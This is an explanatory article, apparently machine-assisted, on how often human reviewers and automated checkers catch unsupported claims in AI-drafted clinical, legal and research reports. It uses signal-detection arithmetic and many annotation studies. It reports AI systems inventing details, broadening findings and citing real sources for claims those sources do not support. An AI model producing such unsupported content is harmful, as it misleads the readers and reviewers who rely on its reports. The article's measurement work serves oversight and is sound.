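# How Well Human Reviewers Catch Unsupported Conclusions in AI-Drafted Reports

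## What an unsupported conclusion is and how detection is measured

AI systems now draft clinical notes, police reports, consultancy studies and research papers. Most of them use large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate fluent text. The usual safeguard is for a person to check the draft against its source material and correct it before anyone relies on it. Some institutions want to require this review. In September 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed requiring a human to verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing that lawyers prepare with generative AI, according to *GauntletScore* (2026), a paper on automated fact-checking. The protection such a rule gives depends on how often reviewers notice errors.

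The *record* is the material a report should be based on, such as a patient chart, a transcript, a dataset or the cited papers. An *unsupported conclusion* is a statement in the report that the record does not establish, whether or not it is true. The *reviewer* is the person who checks the draft before it goes out.

### Truth, support and authorship

A reviewer may have to judge whether a sentence is true, whether the record supports it, or whether a machine wrote it. Checking a draft against its record means judging support, which is easy to confuse with the other two judgments.

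If a clinical note describes a patient as a lifelong non-smoker but nobody asked her, the statement is unsupported even if it is true. A faithful summary of a mistaken chart is supported but false. Knowing whether a person or an AI wrote a statement doesn't establish whether it is supported or true, since people write unsupported sentences too. Police supervisors were unable to tell AI-drafted reports from human ones, but that does not show whether they would notice a wrong statement in either.

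Some evaluations require separate judgments of whether the cited source supports a claim and whether the claim is true. The instructions for *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for long AI research reports, allow only the cited source to be used for the first judgment but all available evidence for the second. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, showed how much the two judgments can differ. They took 843 items labelled by whether a study's conclusion was yes or no, and ran a program on them that checks whether a passage supports a claim. The program's results agreed with the labels almost no better than chance (a kappa of 0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

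### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the most explicit definition of support, called Attributable to Identified Sources. A sentence *s* is attributable to source passages *P* if an ordinary hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*".

A sentence must be interpretable before anyone can judge whether a source supports it. "He was 25 years old" cannot be judged until context shows that it means "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released". A passage that gives Harrison's birth date (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports the full version, even if it never states his age. Support therefore includes what follows from the source by simple arithmetic or common knowledge, but all of the information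 in the sentence must follow. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to fail any output that was misleadingly worded, lacked important context or changed even slight details.

The test requires judgment, and people applying it sometimes disagree. Five trained annotators judged each item, and on summaries of news articles, any two of them agreed about attribution 89 percent of the time. When two of the researchers judged a small set, they were stricter than the annotators, mostly where the wording was vague (for instance, when it was unclear whether "mayer" in the source was the John Mayer of the question). Even with practice, annotators needed over four minutes on average per news summary.

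The same experiment also gives a reason to judge support separately from authorship. Annotators judged the highlights journalists had written for their own articles, and only 54 percent of the interpretable ones passed. Summaries from three AI systems passed at rates between 87 and 99 percent, and the system that copied sentences verbatim had the highest rate.

### Six sentences and one record

An invented example shows the main ways in which a sentence can fail. Here is the whole record:

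1. Ward 6 began using a new bed alarm on 3 March.
2. Staff logged nine falls on the ward in February and five in March.
3. Two extra night nurses joined the ward on 10 March.
4. Every patient on the ward in those months was over 70. Nobody logged falls on other wards.
5. The manufacturer's manual explains how to install the alarm and test its battery.

An AI system turns this into a report with the following six sentences, all of which read equally well.

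| Sentence in the report | Relation to the record | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|
| "Staff logged four fewer falls in March than in February." | Supported | Find line 2 and subtract |
| "The ward introduced the alarm on 3 March, after a two-day training course." | Invented detail | Read every line and notice that none mentions training |
| "Staffing remained constant across both months." | Contradiction | Find line 3 and connect it with the sentence |
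| "Older hospital patients fall less often on wards with bed alarms." | Over-generalisation | Compare the scope of the sentence with one ward over two months |
| "The new alarm prevented four falls in March." | Cause inferred from a sequence | Ask what else changed (the nurses), and whether chance could explain the drop |
| "The manufacturer's manual documents the alarm's effect on falls." | Real source, wrong claim | Open the manual and look for anything about falls |

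A reviewer can catch a contradiction by finding the one line in the record that conflicts with it. To be sure a detail was invented, the reviewer has to search the entire record, which is quick for five lines and slow for a 300-page chart. An invented detail also tends to share a sentence with something correct. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tested whether language models could back up clinical claims with verbatim quotes, calls this "unsupported addition", meaning that the quote fully establishes one part of the claim but not the rest. In that test, most models' quotes gave at least partial support to the vast majority of claims, but full support ranged from 33.8 to 79.0 percent depending on the model. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the AI answers at the top of Google's search results, gives an example. A parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped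 their head, and the answer included an instruction to keep the child awake that appeared in none of the cited pages.

The causal sentence is harder to catch because its facts are accurate. The alarm was new, and there were four fewer falls. But the record does not show that the alarm caused the decrease, and a reviewer who checks the facts one at a time will find no error.

A report can also cite a real source for a claim it doesn't support. A reviewer can catch a fabricated reference, of the kind that has appeared in print, by searching a library catalogue, but a genuine source passes that check. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) checked numbers in research papers written by AI agents against the agents' own files. Annotators found 53 unsupported numbers, of which 47 were real values taken from the wrong place: a standard deviation presented as a mean, a baseline model's score credited to the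 new model, one run's result presented as an average over several. (Weighted to represent all claims, the wrong-place share was 81 percent.) A reviewer who searches the files for such a number will find it and may well stop there. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) gives a rough frequency for citations to real papers in biomedical answers. Two AI judges, reading only titles and abstracts, rated 15.9 and 10.6 percent of them as not supporting the claim.

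### Over-generalisation in summaries of research

Broadening a finding is probably the least noticeable of these failures. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured it directly in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, a study of 4,900 summaries by ten language models. The models summarized 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full-length medical articles. For the full-length articles, the study also included summaries by experts at NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for physicians.

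They coded a conclusion as generalised if it dropped the quantity or the group of participants and referred to a whole category ("parental warmth is protective"), moved a past-tense result into the present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation. In one of their examples, the original conclusion about dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, specified two weekly doses, a comparison with placebo and a period of 26 weeks, and reported no effect on body mass index. In the AI summary, dulaglutide was described as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes.

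Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. When given a plain request to summarise the same abstracts, ChatGPT-4o produced 65 summaries with a generalised conclusion and LLaMA 3.3 70B produced 89. Across three prompts, such conclusions were 26 to 73 percentage points more common in summaries by ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek than in the originals. Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals, though the difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to significant (40 summaries against 20 abstracts, p = 0.064). Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies increased the odds of a generalised conclusion, with an odds ratio of 1.90 against the plain prompt.

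On the full-length articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the expert summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles themselves. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, which covered the study's publication in *Royal Society Open Science*, overstated the result as five times more likely. When an event is common, an increase in its odds is proportionally larger than the increase in its share. For example, going from 20 to 65 percent roughly triples the share but multiplies the odds by more than seven.

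It is less clear how many of these broadened conclusions a reviewer should reject. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as broadening, though many readers would accept it, and they did not assess whether the evidence warranted the broader claim. They used the original wording as the standard. That is defensible for a summary, and it fits the rule that slight changes of detail fail the "according to" test, but the percentages should not be read as rates of serious error. The models also date from early 2025 or before. In a follow-up, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) examined how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret unquantified sentences such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". They warned that such sentences can prompt over-generalisation when audiences read them differently. A reviewer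 may therefore read a sentence more narrowly than its eventual readers will.

### Catch rate, false flags, sensitivity and threshold

To measure detection, researchers need to know which statements were unsupported. They can have experts label natural errors, or they can use *planted errors*, which they insert into a text on purpose. Either way, two proportions describe the reviewer:

- The *catch rate* H is the share of unsupported statements that the reviewer flags or corrects.
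- The *false-flag rate* F is the share of sound statements that the reviewer wrongly flags.

Neither means much alone, since a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect catch rate. Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists use for judgements under uncertainty, combines them. It assumes that each statement arouses some amount of doubt, that unsupported statements arouse more of it on average, and that the reviewer flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. If the amounts of doubt follow two bell curves of equal width, then

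d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with proportion p of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. *Sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the two curves. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell unsupported statements from sound ones at all. The *flagging threshold*, c, is a measure of how much doubt the reviewer needs before flagging a statement. A higher c means fewer correct flags and fewer false ones.

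A reviewer with a catch rate of 0.6 and a false-flag rate of 0.1 has a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about 0.5, which indicates moderate discrimination and some reluctance to flag. In a report with 40 claims, 4 of them unsupported, this reviewer can expect to catch 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 unsupported claims and flag 36 × 0.1 = 3.6 sound ones. More flags are wrong than right, even though the reviewer is six times as likely to flag a given unsupported claim as a given sound one.

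If catches are independent, the probability of catching all four errors is 0.6⁴, or about 0.13, and an even chance of catching all four requires a catch rate of about 0.84. But catches may not be independent. For example, if all four errors depend on a page that the reviewer either opens or doesn't, the probability of catching all four could be as high as 0.6.

Two other measures common in this literature can make a reviewer look better than they are. The *acceptance rate*, the share of all AI statements that the reviewer passes as correct, is 85 percent here, and it would be the same for someone who flagged six claims at random. Overall accuracy is more misleading, because our reviewer judges 34.8 of 40 claims correctly, or 87 percent, while a colleague who approves the report unread scores 90 percent. *Over-reliance*, the acceptance of AI output that is wrong, is 40 percent here and is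 more informative because it is calculated only from the AI's errors.

Results from five automated checkers show why sensitivity and threshold need to be measured separately. Goo and colleagues ran the checkers on 208 claim-and-passage pairs that humans had labelled. The d′ and c values below are calculated from the published rates, and the same arithmetic applies to human reviewers.

| Checker | Catch rate | False-flag rate | d′ | c |
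|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 0.54 | 0.10 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| OpenScholar's checker | 0.92 | 0.50 | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.54 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| RAGAS | 0.96 | 0.70 | 1.2 | −1.1 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 0.97 | 0.75 | 1.2 | −1.3 |

DeBERTa-NLI has a much higher catch rate than AttrScore-3B almost entirely because it flags statements more readily. The five models are about equally good at telling supported statements from unsupported ones.

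Catch rates also depend on how subtle the errors are. Goo and colleagues set a flagging threshold that caught 90 percent of easy cases, in which the passage came from elsewhere in the same paper and had little to do with the claim. The same threshold caught only 37 percent of harder cases, in which the passage was on topic but didn't support the claim. Similarly, studies of human reviewers that use crude planted errors may overstate how well reviewers catch subtle ones.

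### How common unsupported statements are

The number of errors a reviewer has to catch varies greatly between systems and studies. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine public AI services in August 2025, of which 168 were debate questions and 135 came from experts in various fields. Some services were search engines that write short answers, and others were *deep research* systems, which search the web in many steps and write a long report with citations. Software split each answer into statements, fetched the listed sources and had a language model judge every pair of statement and source, about 80,000 in all. A statement counted as unsupported if it was relevant to the question and none of the listed sources backed it.

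The last column here is a product of the published averages, so it is only approximate.

| System | Statements per answer | Relevant | Unsupported, of relevant | Unsupported per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 141.6 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 15 |
| YouChat deep research | 52.7 | 45.5% | 74.6% | 18 |
| GPT-5 web search | 34.9 | 41.1% | 58.9% | 8 |
| Perplexity deep research | 30.1 | 22.5% | 97.5% | 7 |
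| Copilot Think Deeper | 36.7 | 13.2% | 90.2% | 4 |
| Gemini deep research | 23.9 | 12.4% | 53.6% | 2 |

About 97.5 percent of Perplexity's relevant statements were unsupported, but each answer contained only about seven such statements, supported or not. GPT-5's deep research had by far the lowest unsupported rate, yet a typical report still contained about fifteen unsupported statements scattered among more than a hundred sound ones. That report is arguably harder to review than a Perplexity answer.

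These numbers deserve some caution. The AI judge's verdicts correlated only moderately with human labels (0.62, on 100 checks), and about 15 percent of the source pages could not be read, so some statements may have had support on those pages. Gemini's citation accuracy is also inconsistent, at 50.3 percent in the results table and 40.3 percent in the text, and four of GPT-5's scores are, oddly, either 87.5 percent or its complement, 12.5 percent.

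In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) used 130 research questions to test 14 newer models with web search. They checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the specific claim. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, links worked at least 94 percent of the time and pages were on topic at least 80 percent of the time. Pages supported the claim between 39 percent (GPT-5 Mini) and 77 percent (Claude Opus 4.5) of the time, with GPT-5.4 at 48 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 49 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 at 54 percent. A reviewer who only clicks the link and glances at the page will therefore often be reassured about claims that the page does not support.

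Raising the limit on search steps and other tool calls from 2 to 150 lowered GPT-5.4's support rate from 79 to 17 percent and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80 to 58 percent, while links and relevance held up. The absolute support rates are probably somewhat too low, because an AI judge did the scoring and counted uncertain cases as failures. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, though the citation may not have been meant to cover them all.

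Other recent figures are much lower. *GauntletScore* cites a leaderboard of 22 October 2026 from the company Vectara, on which the latest models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic had hallucination rates between 6.5 and 19.2 percent, even though each model was given the source document. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports an analysis in which the cited sources did not support one in nine claims. Part of the gap arises because summarising a supplied document is easier than finding and combining dozens of sources.

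Another part reflects what counts as an error. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined AI-Q, Nvidia's open-source deep research system, and found errors in 30.9 percent of the sentences they sampled from the component that assembles the final report. Of the errors in finished reports that they traced to that component, only about 31 percent were hallucinations, meaning content not fully supported by the material the component had received. The rest were citation errors, such as a sound sentence with no reference.

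The measured rate of unsupported content also depends on whether responses or individual statements are counted. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises work by Wu and colleagues in which 50 to 90 percent of responses lacked full support, as did about 30 percent of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search. These figures are compatible because a response lacks full support if even one of its statements is unsupported. If each statement independently had a 10 percent chance of being unsupported, a response with 20 statements would have an 88 percent chance of containing at least one unsupported statement.

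A checker's strictness alone can change the measured error rate. Goo and colleagues applied five checkers to the same AI outputs and got unsupported rates ranging from about 3 to 18 percent. The 40-claim example shows how this happens. The reviewer flags six claims and would report an error rate of 15 percent, although the true rate is 10 percent. That true rate is near the low end of what studies of long AI reports have found.

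## Annotation studies in which people check each sentence against its source

To calculate a catch rate, researchers need a list of the errors in the text. They usually get it by paying annotators to compare an AI text with its source and mark whatever the source does not support. Other experiments then use these labels as an answer key. The labels also show how well people check a text when checking is their whole task.

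### How annotation works

Researchers split the text into units, which may be whole responses, sentences, single claims or *spans* (runs of words). Annotators read each unit alongside the source and choose a label. If they disagree, they discuss the case, take a vote or ask another expert to decide.

*RAGTruth* (2024) is an early large collection of annotated answers that language models based on supplied documents. Its annotators had degrees in English, communications or similar fields. They saw a source and six AI responses on one page, and two of them independently marked the unsupported words in each response. *LettuceDetect* (2025), a paper on automatic error detection, explains that they also classified each marked span as conflicting with the source or introducing baseless information, and as evident or subtle. In a response about quartiles, for example, an annotator marked "highest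 75%" as an evident conflict because the source had "lowest 75% or highest 25%".

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, used a more elaborate procedure to label 2,044 sentences from 412 AI summaries. Their two annotators, both graduate students who had published on trustworthy AI, first had to pass a quiz on difficult cases. Finding the relevant passage took most of the annotators' time, so a program highlighted likely passages whenever they selected a sentence. A second annotator reviewed each label. Five language models then checked the clear-cut labels, and the annotators rechecked any that differed from a model's. According to the acknowledgements, a reader still corrected dozens of annotation errors.

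Annotators know that they are looking for errors, have the source open and get paid for the time it takes. Ordinary reviewers rarely have all these advantages. A doctor approving a note between patients, for example, has to open the chart and has good reason to be quick. Annotators' results are therefore a rough upper limit on what ordinary review catches, though a doctor who examined the patient may notice an error that no annotator could find from the chart.

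Even careful reviewers probably catch fewer errors when sources are long. For *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues collected up to six annotations for each AI answer. The sources averaged 9,300 characters, and the longest had 94,000. They warn that even the most vigilant annotators may miss subtle errors in such long material. For *FABLES* (2024), a study of AI summaries of novels, Kim, Chang and colleagues recruited people who had already read the books.

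### Agreement beyond chance

Without an independent answer key, researchers usually judge the quality of labels by how often annotators agree. Raw agreement is misleading when errors are rare. Suppose that two annotators check the same 100 sentences and each flags ten:

| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| A passes | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

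They agree on 88 sentences, which sounds good. But two people who each flagged ten sentences at random would agree on about 82, because they would both flag 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent and both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent. *Cohen's kappa* is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the annotators achieved. With p_o for observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

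If each annotator had flagged half of the sentences and they had still agreed on 88, kappa would have been 0.76.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a collection of long solutions with experts' notes on the errors, reports both percent agreement and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Two reviewers of arguments about surgery agreed on 79.9 percent of sentences, with a kappa of 0.58. Two clinicians working on multiple-choice medical questions agreed only 60.8 percent of the time, but their kappa was 0.51 because chance produces much less agreement when there are five possible answers. Programmers judging whether code worked agreed 96.6 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.93.

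Agreement is also higher when the errors are artificial. For *LongNovel* (2026), a test set of novel summaries, two researchers labelled pairs of summaries, only one of which contained errors. Kappa ranged from 0.82 for errors about time to 1.00 for several other types, including numerical and causal errors. The same two people revised and annotated the summaries, so their agreement is little evidence of how well readers would identify errors they had never seen.

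Tests of detection software suggest that artificial errors are easier to detect than natural ones. Chen and colleagues trained a detector on each of several datasets and measured its F1, a score that combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct. The score was 99.6 percent on HaluEval, for which a model was asked to produce errors, and between 66 and 69 percent on errors that models had made naturally.

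### What annotators dispute

Many borderline cases depend on how much outside knowledge a reader may use. In one source that Ding and colleagues used, the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986. In the AI summary, he won the Masters Tournament six times. This is a paraphrase to a reader who knows that the winner gets a green jacket, but an unsupported claim to one who doesn't. The "according to" test relies on an ordinary hearer but does not specify how much that hearer knows about golf.

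About 9 percent of the sentences in their dataset needed outside knowledge in this way. Fewer than 1 percent had ambiguous wording. One of these said a factory was relocated "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007", which the source supports if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move. Around 15 percent of sentences were plainly unfaithful. If annotators had also failed every sentence that needed outside knowledge, the error rate would have been about 24 percent.

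*FaithBench* (2025), an earlier collection by Bao, Li and colleagues, also had labels for borderline cases. Annotators could call an unsupported detail "benign" if world knowledge or common sense made it acceptable, or "questionable" if people might reasonably disagree about it. Ding and colleagues found that annotators had given some of these labels to ordinary errors. One summary described the golfer Camilo Villegas as "tying the record" with two holes-in-one, but the record was for the five that all players combined scored that day. Of four annotators, one had called something in that sentence benign and two had called something in it questionable. Ding and colleagues labelled it fabricated. The mistake may have looked debatable because the source mentions both the two holes-in-one and the record.

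### Whether smaller units help

Most benchmarks of AI summaries have one human label per summary, and annotators are supposed to fail a summary if even one sentence is unsupported. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether annotators apply that rule. They had five language models score every sentence in four benchmarks, then compared the human labels with each summary's lowest sentence score, which the rule requires, and with its average score. The average matched the human labels better for all five models on two benchmarks and for three of the five on the other two, so annotators seem to pass summaries that are mostly supported.

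However, one of the two clear results, from HaluEval, is doubtful because Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT rather than people as that dataset's annotator. The other three benchmarks still contain errors that people missed. An annotator rechecked 51 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had passed, and confirmed that 37 were unsupported. The share of passed summaries with such flags varied widely across the three benchmarks, at 2, 7 and 40 percent.

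Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern within sentences, as people had passed some sentences that contained an unsupported claim. So asking about smaller units probably helps annotators find more errors, but it does not always raise agreement. In *RAGTruth*, two annotators agreed on 91.8 percent of whole responses but only 78.8 percent of spans, since both could object to a response and still mark different words.

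In *LongEval* (2023), a set of guidelines for evaluating long summaries, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues found that annotators' overall scores varied less when they judged clause by clause. This is compatible with the previous finding, though it looks like the opposite, because individual disagreements can cancel out in an overall score. Consistent overall scores are useful for ranking AI systems, but a reviewer correcting a document needs to find the particular errors.

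### Re-examining labels after a model's verdict

If human labels miss errors, a second look should change some of them. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) used two benchmarks of news summaries, QAGS-C (235 summaries) and SummEval (1,600). They asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to check each summary, give a reason and quote the first unsupported words they found. The original label and the two models' verdicts did not all agree on 41 summaries in QAGS-C and 242 in SummEval. Two human adjudicators re-examined all 41 from QAGS-C and the first 100 from SummEval.

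The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed summaries re-examined | 41 | 100 |
| Original labels changed | 22 | 78 |
| Changed from supported to unsupported | 16 | 56 |
| Changed from unsupported to supported | 6 | 22 |

Most of the changes were from supported to unsupported. In SummEval, a summary counts as supported only if three experts all gave it the top score for consistency, so in 56 cases all three had missed or forgiven something that the adjudicators considered an error. The share of summaries labelled unsupported rose from 51.9 to 56.2 percent in QAGS-C and from 18.4 to 20.5 percent in SummEval. The SummEval increase is probably too small, because it leaves the other 142 disputed labels unchanged.

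But the models' verdicts could well have swayed the adjudicators, two of the paper's authors, who saw the original label and both models' reasons and quotations before deciding. They also worked from their own definitions of hallucination. If they still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote decided the label, and the two models' verdicts counted as two of the five votes. No comparison group judged the same summaries without the models' output, so there is no way to know how many labels a second look alone would have changed.

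When a model flagged an error in a summary that the original annotators had passed, the adjudicators agreed with the model in 72 of 78 cases. They agreed in only 28 of 63 cases when a model cleared a summary that the annotators had failed. This difference could be legitimate, since an error is easy to verify once someone has pointed to it. It could also mean that the adjudicators tended to fail a summary whenever anyone had questioned it. Atasoy and colleagues noticed a general preference for the hallucination label and acknowledged that the models' explanations may have influenced decisions. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by mixing in false allegations with equally detailed reasons and counting how many the adjudicators accepted.

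The study shows that many of these labels were open to challenge, but it is weaker evidence that the new labels are correct. The models' higher accuracy against the new labels is partly circular. The study also could not reveal errors that the annotators and both models all missed, because nobody re-examined the summaries on which they agreed.

### Experts and models compared

Recchia and colleagues come closer to measuring catch rates directly. They had experts and language models look for errors in AI-written answers about medicine and law, in computer code, and in arguments about the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The experts judged whether the reasoning was correct, often using the internet, and had no fixed record to check it against. The results are therefore about truth more than support, but finding a flaw in a long, fluent text is a similar task.

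The table shows catch and false-flag rates calculated from their published figures. The model in each row is the one with the highest overall accuracy of the five tested.

| Material | Human catch rate | Human false-flag rate | Model | Model catch rate | Model false-flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to hard medical questions | 44% | 8% | o3-mini | 78% | 0% |
| Sentences about surgery | 90% | 9% | o3-mini | 85% | 6% |
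| Sentences about law | 82% | 4% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86% | 8% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 87% | 1% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 30% |
| Computer code | 98% | 1% | o3-mini | 98% | 3% |

The human results are for one expert per item, except in surgery, where they are the majority verdict of three clinicians. The high rates for surgery, law and Lojban are somewhat inflated because Recchia and colleagues kept only sentences on which their original reviewers had agreed. In surgery, this removed about one in five sentences. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

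Recchia and colleagues chose difficult medical questions so that GPT-4 would get 80 percent wrong, and its long answers defended those wrong choices. The two clinicians who first reviewed each answer took a median of 29 minutes per question. The 44 percent catch rate comes from another clinician, whose results the researchers compared with the answer key. It suggests that time and expertise are not enough to catch errors when an argument is plausible and the reviewer isn't sure of the answer.

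Partway through, the researchers told the original reviewers that the model got only 20 percent of these questions right. One clinician's agreement with the model then fell from 69.1 to 57.6 percent. Agreement among the pool of doctors who provided the second opinion hardly changed, from 53.7 to 54.1 percent. This was not a controlled test, because the warning came with a new batch of questions. Still, the doctors agreed with the model far more often than its 20 percent accuracy justified.

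Finding the specific error was harder than rejecting the answer. On the flawed medical answers, the clinician's description of the problem matched the reference description only 34 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for o3-mini. (Another language model judged the matches, and it may have favoured certain ways of describing an error.)

Both people and models did worst on arguments that reached the right verdict about a piece of code through faulty reasoning. In most of these, only one of two programmers noticed any flaw. Their descriptions matched 26 percent of the time, and the best model reached 24 percent. These arguments are the study's closest equivalent to true but unsupported conclusions, and a correct conclusion seems to make people much less likely to notice a bad argument for it.

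### Clinicians rating summaries against full charts

In clinical studies, raters have a record to check against. The number of errors they report depends heavily on what the researchers ask them to do.

In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), seven primary care doctors wrote 70 simulated patient records. For each record, GPT-4 and one of the doctors wrote separate summaries of about 100 words, and three other doctors from the group rated both with the full record available. In their comments, the raters noted 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the doctors' summaries.

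They labelled only one of the 11 a hallucination. The AI summary attributed a higher dose of diabetes medication to "worsening control", but the record showed that the dose went up because the patient had tolerated the lower one. The summary gave an invented reason for a real dose increase, much like the claim that a new bed alarm prevented falls.

The raters gave each summary eight scores for general qualities such as accuracy and usefulness, and could add comments. They did not have to judge each sentence, so the 11 inaccuracies are only those that a rater chose to write down. The ratings were meant to be blind, but raters correctly identified the author 89.8 percent of the time.

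Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, used a more systematic method to evaluate summaries of 100 real emergency visits. Two emergency medicine residents checked each summary section by section for inaccuracies, hallucinations and omissions. They found hallucinations in 42 percent of GPT-4's summaries and omissions in 47 percent. Ten percent had inaccuracies, which were statements that contradicted the note or were otherwise false. Only a third of the summaries had no errors.

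The closer check probably explains some of the difference from the primary care study, but the texts differed too. These summaries were over twice as long, and 15 of the 48 hallucinations were words the model filled in where software had removed identifying details from the notes. One of those was the most dangerous error in the study, a summary that attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke when the diagnosis was migraine. Another 11 hallucinations were details of outpatient follow-up that were not in the notes. Williams and colleagues report that reviewers initially agreed 91.9 to 95.8 percent of the time, depending on the error type. These percentages are not corrected for chance, so they may overstate agreement on rare errors.

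Psychiatrists found even more errors when they compared texts phrase by phrase. For *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 rewrite clinical notes in plain language for patients. Three psychiatrists identified 134 errors in 20 rewritten notes, or 6.7 per note, although the rewritten notes in the full study averaged only about 120 words. The most common type was speculation, with 55 instances in 19 of the 20 notes. For example, one original note included the doctor's upcoming vacation, and GPT-3.5 added that this "may impact their ongoing care".

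Some of these errors are clearer than others. One rewritten note turned a package size into an instruction to take an antidepressant three times a day, which any reviewer should reject. Another changed "apologizes" to "expressed regret", which many would let pass. The psychiatrists' agreement was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, and works for more than two raters. Researchers commonly want at least 0.67, so Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues advise caution about the error frequencies.

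All three studies used models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, so their error rates should not be applied to current systems.

### Why the number of errors found is a lower bound

When two annotators both miss an error, nothing in their labels reveals it. Their overlap can still give a rough idea of how many such errors there are. Take the two annotators who each flagged ten sentences out of 100, with four in common, and suppose that all of their flags were right. Together they found 16 errors. Annotator A caught four of the ten errors that B found, which suggests that A's catch rate is about 40 percent. If A's ten catches are 40 percent of the total, there are about 25 errors in the text, and both annotators missed nine of them. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch:

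N ≈ (n_A × n_B) / m = (10 × 10) / 4 = 25

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of errors each annotator found, and m is the number both found. The formula assumes that the two annotators' catches are independent. In practice, both tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low.

If some of the 12 sentences that only one annotator flagged were sound, the formula overestimates the number of errors. The number of flagged sentences is therefore a lower bound only once someone has confirmed each error, which is a limitation where raters disagree as much as the psychiatrists did. Counting only the sentences that both annotators flagged would reduce the number of false flags, but it would leave just four sentences.

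Gaps in the answer key also distort the catch rates that researchers later measure against it. A reviewer who catches eight of the 16 known errors and none of the nine unknown ones has a measured catch rate of 50 percent but a real one of 32 percent. Researchers who plant errors at least know how many they planted.

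## Tests of clinicians and police supervisors reviewing drafts

Researchers at medical journals were planting errors in manuscripts to test reviewers long before AI systems could draft manuscripts. Their trials give a baseline for newer tests with AI text. If doctors catch only a third of the errors in AI-drafted messages, the low rate is not necessarily due to the AI, because experts who review human writing may do no better.

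### Errors planted in papers for peer review

Godlee et al. (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses, or about 25 percent. Some reviewers knew who had written the paper and some had to sign their reports, but neither condition significantly changed how many weaknesses they found.

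One group received the paper in the journal's usual way and did not know about the experiment. Godlee et al. combined its results with those of a group that knew but otherwise had the same instructions, and together they averaged 1.9. The other groups, which all knew, averaged between 1.7 and 2.1. Knowing about the experiment does not seem to have made reviewers much more thorough.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, tested whether training would improve reviewers' work. They chose three published reports of randomised trials, in which researchers assign participants to groups by chance, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. About 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, agreed to take part. After all the reviewers had received the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received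 a self-taught package and a third had no training. Reviewers received the second paper two to three months later and the third about six months after that.

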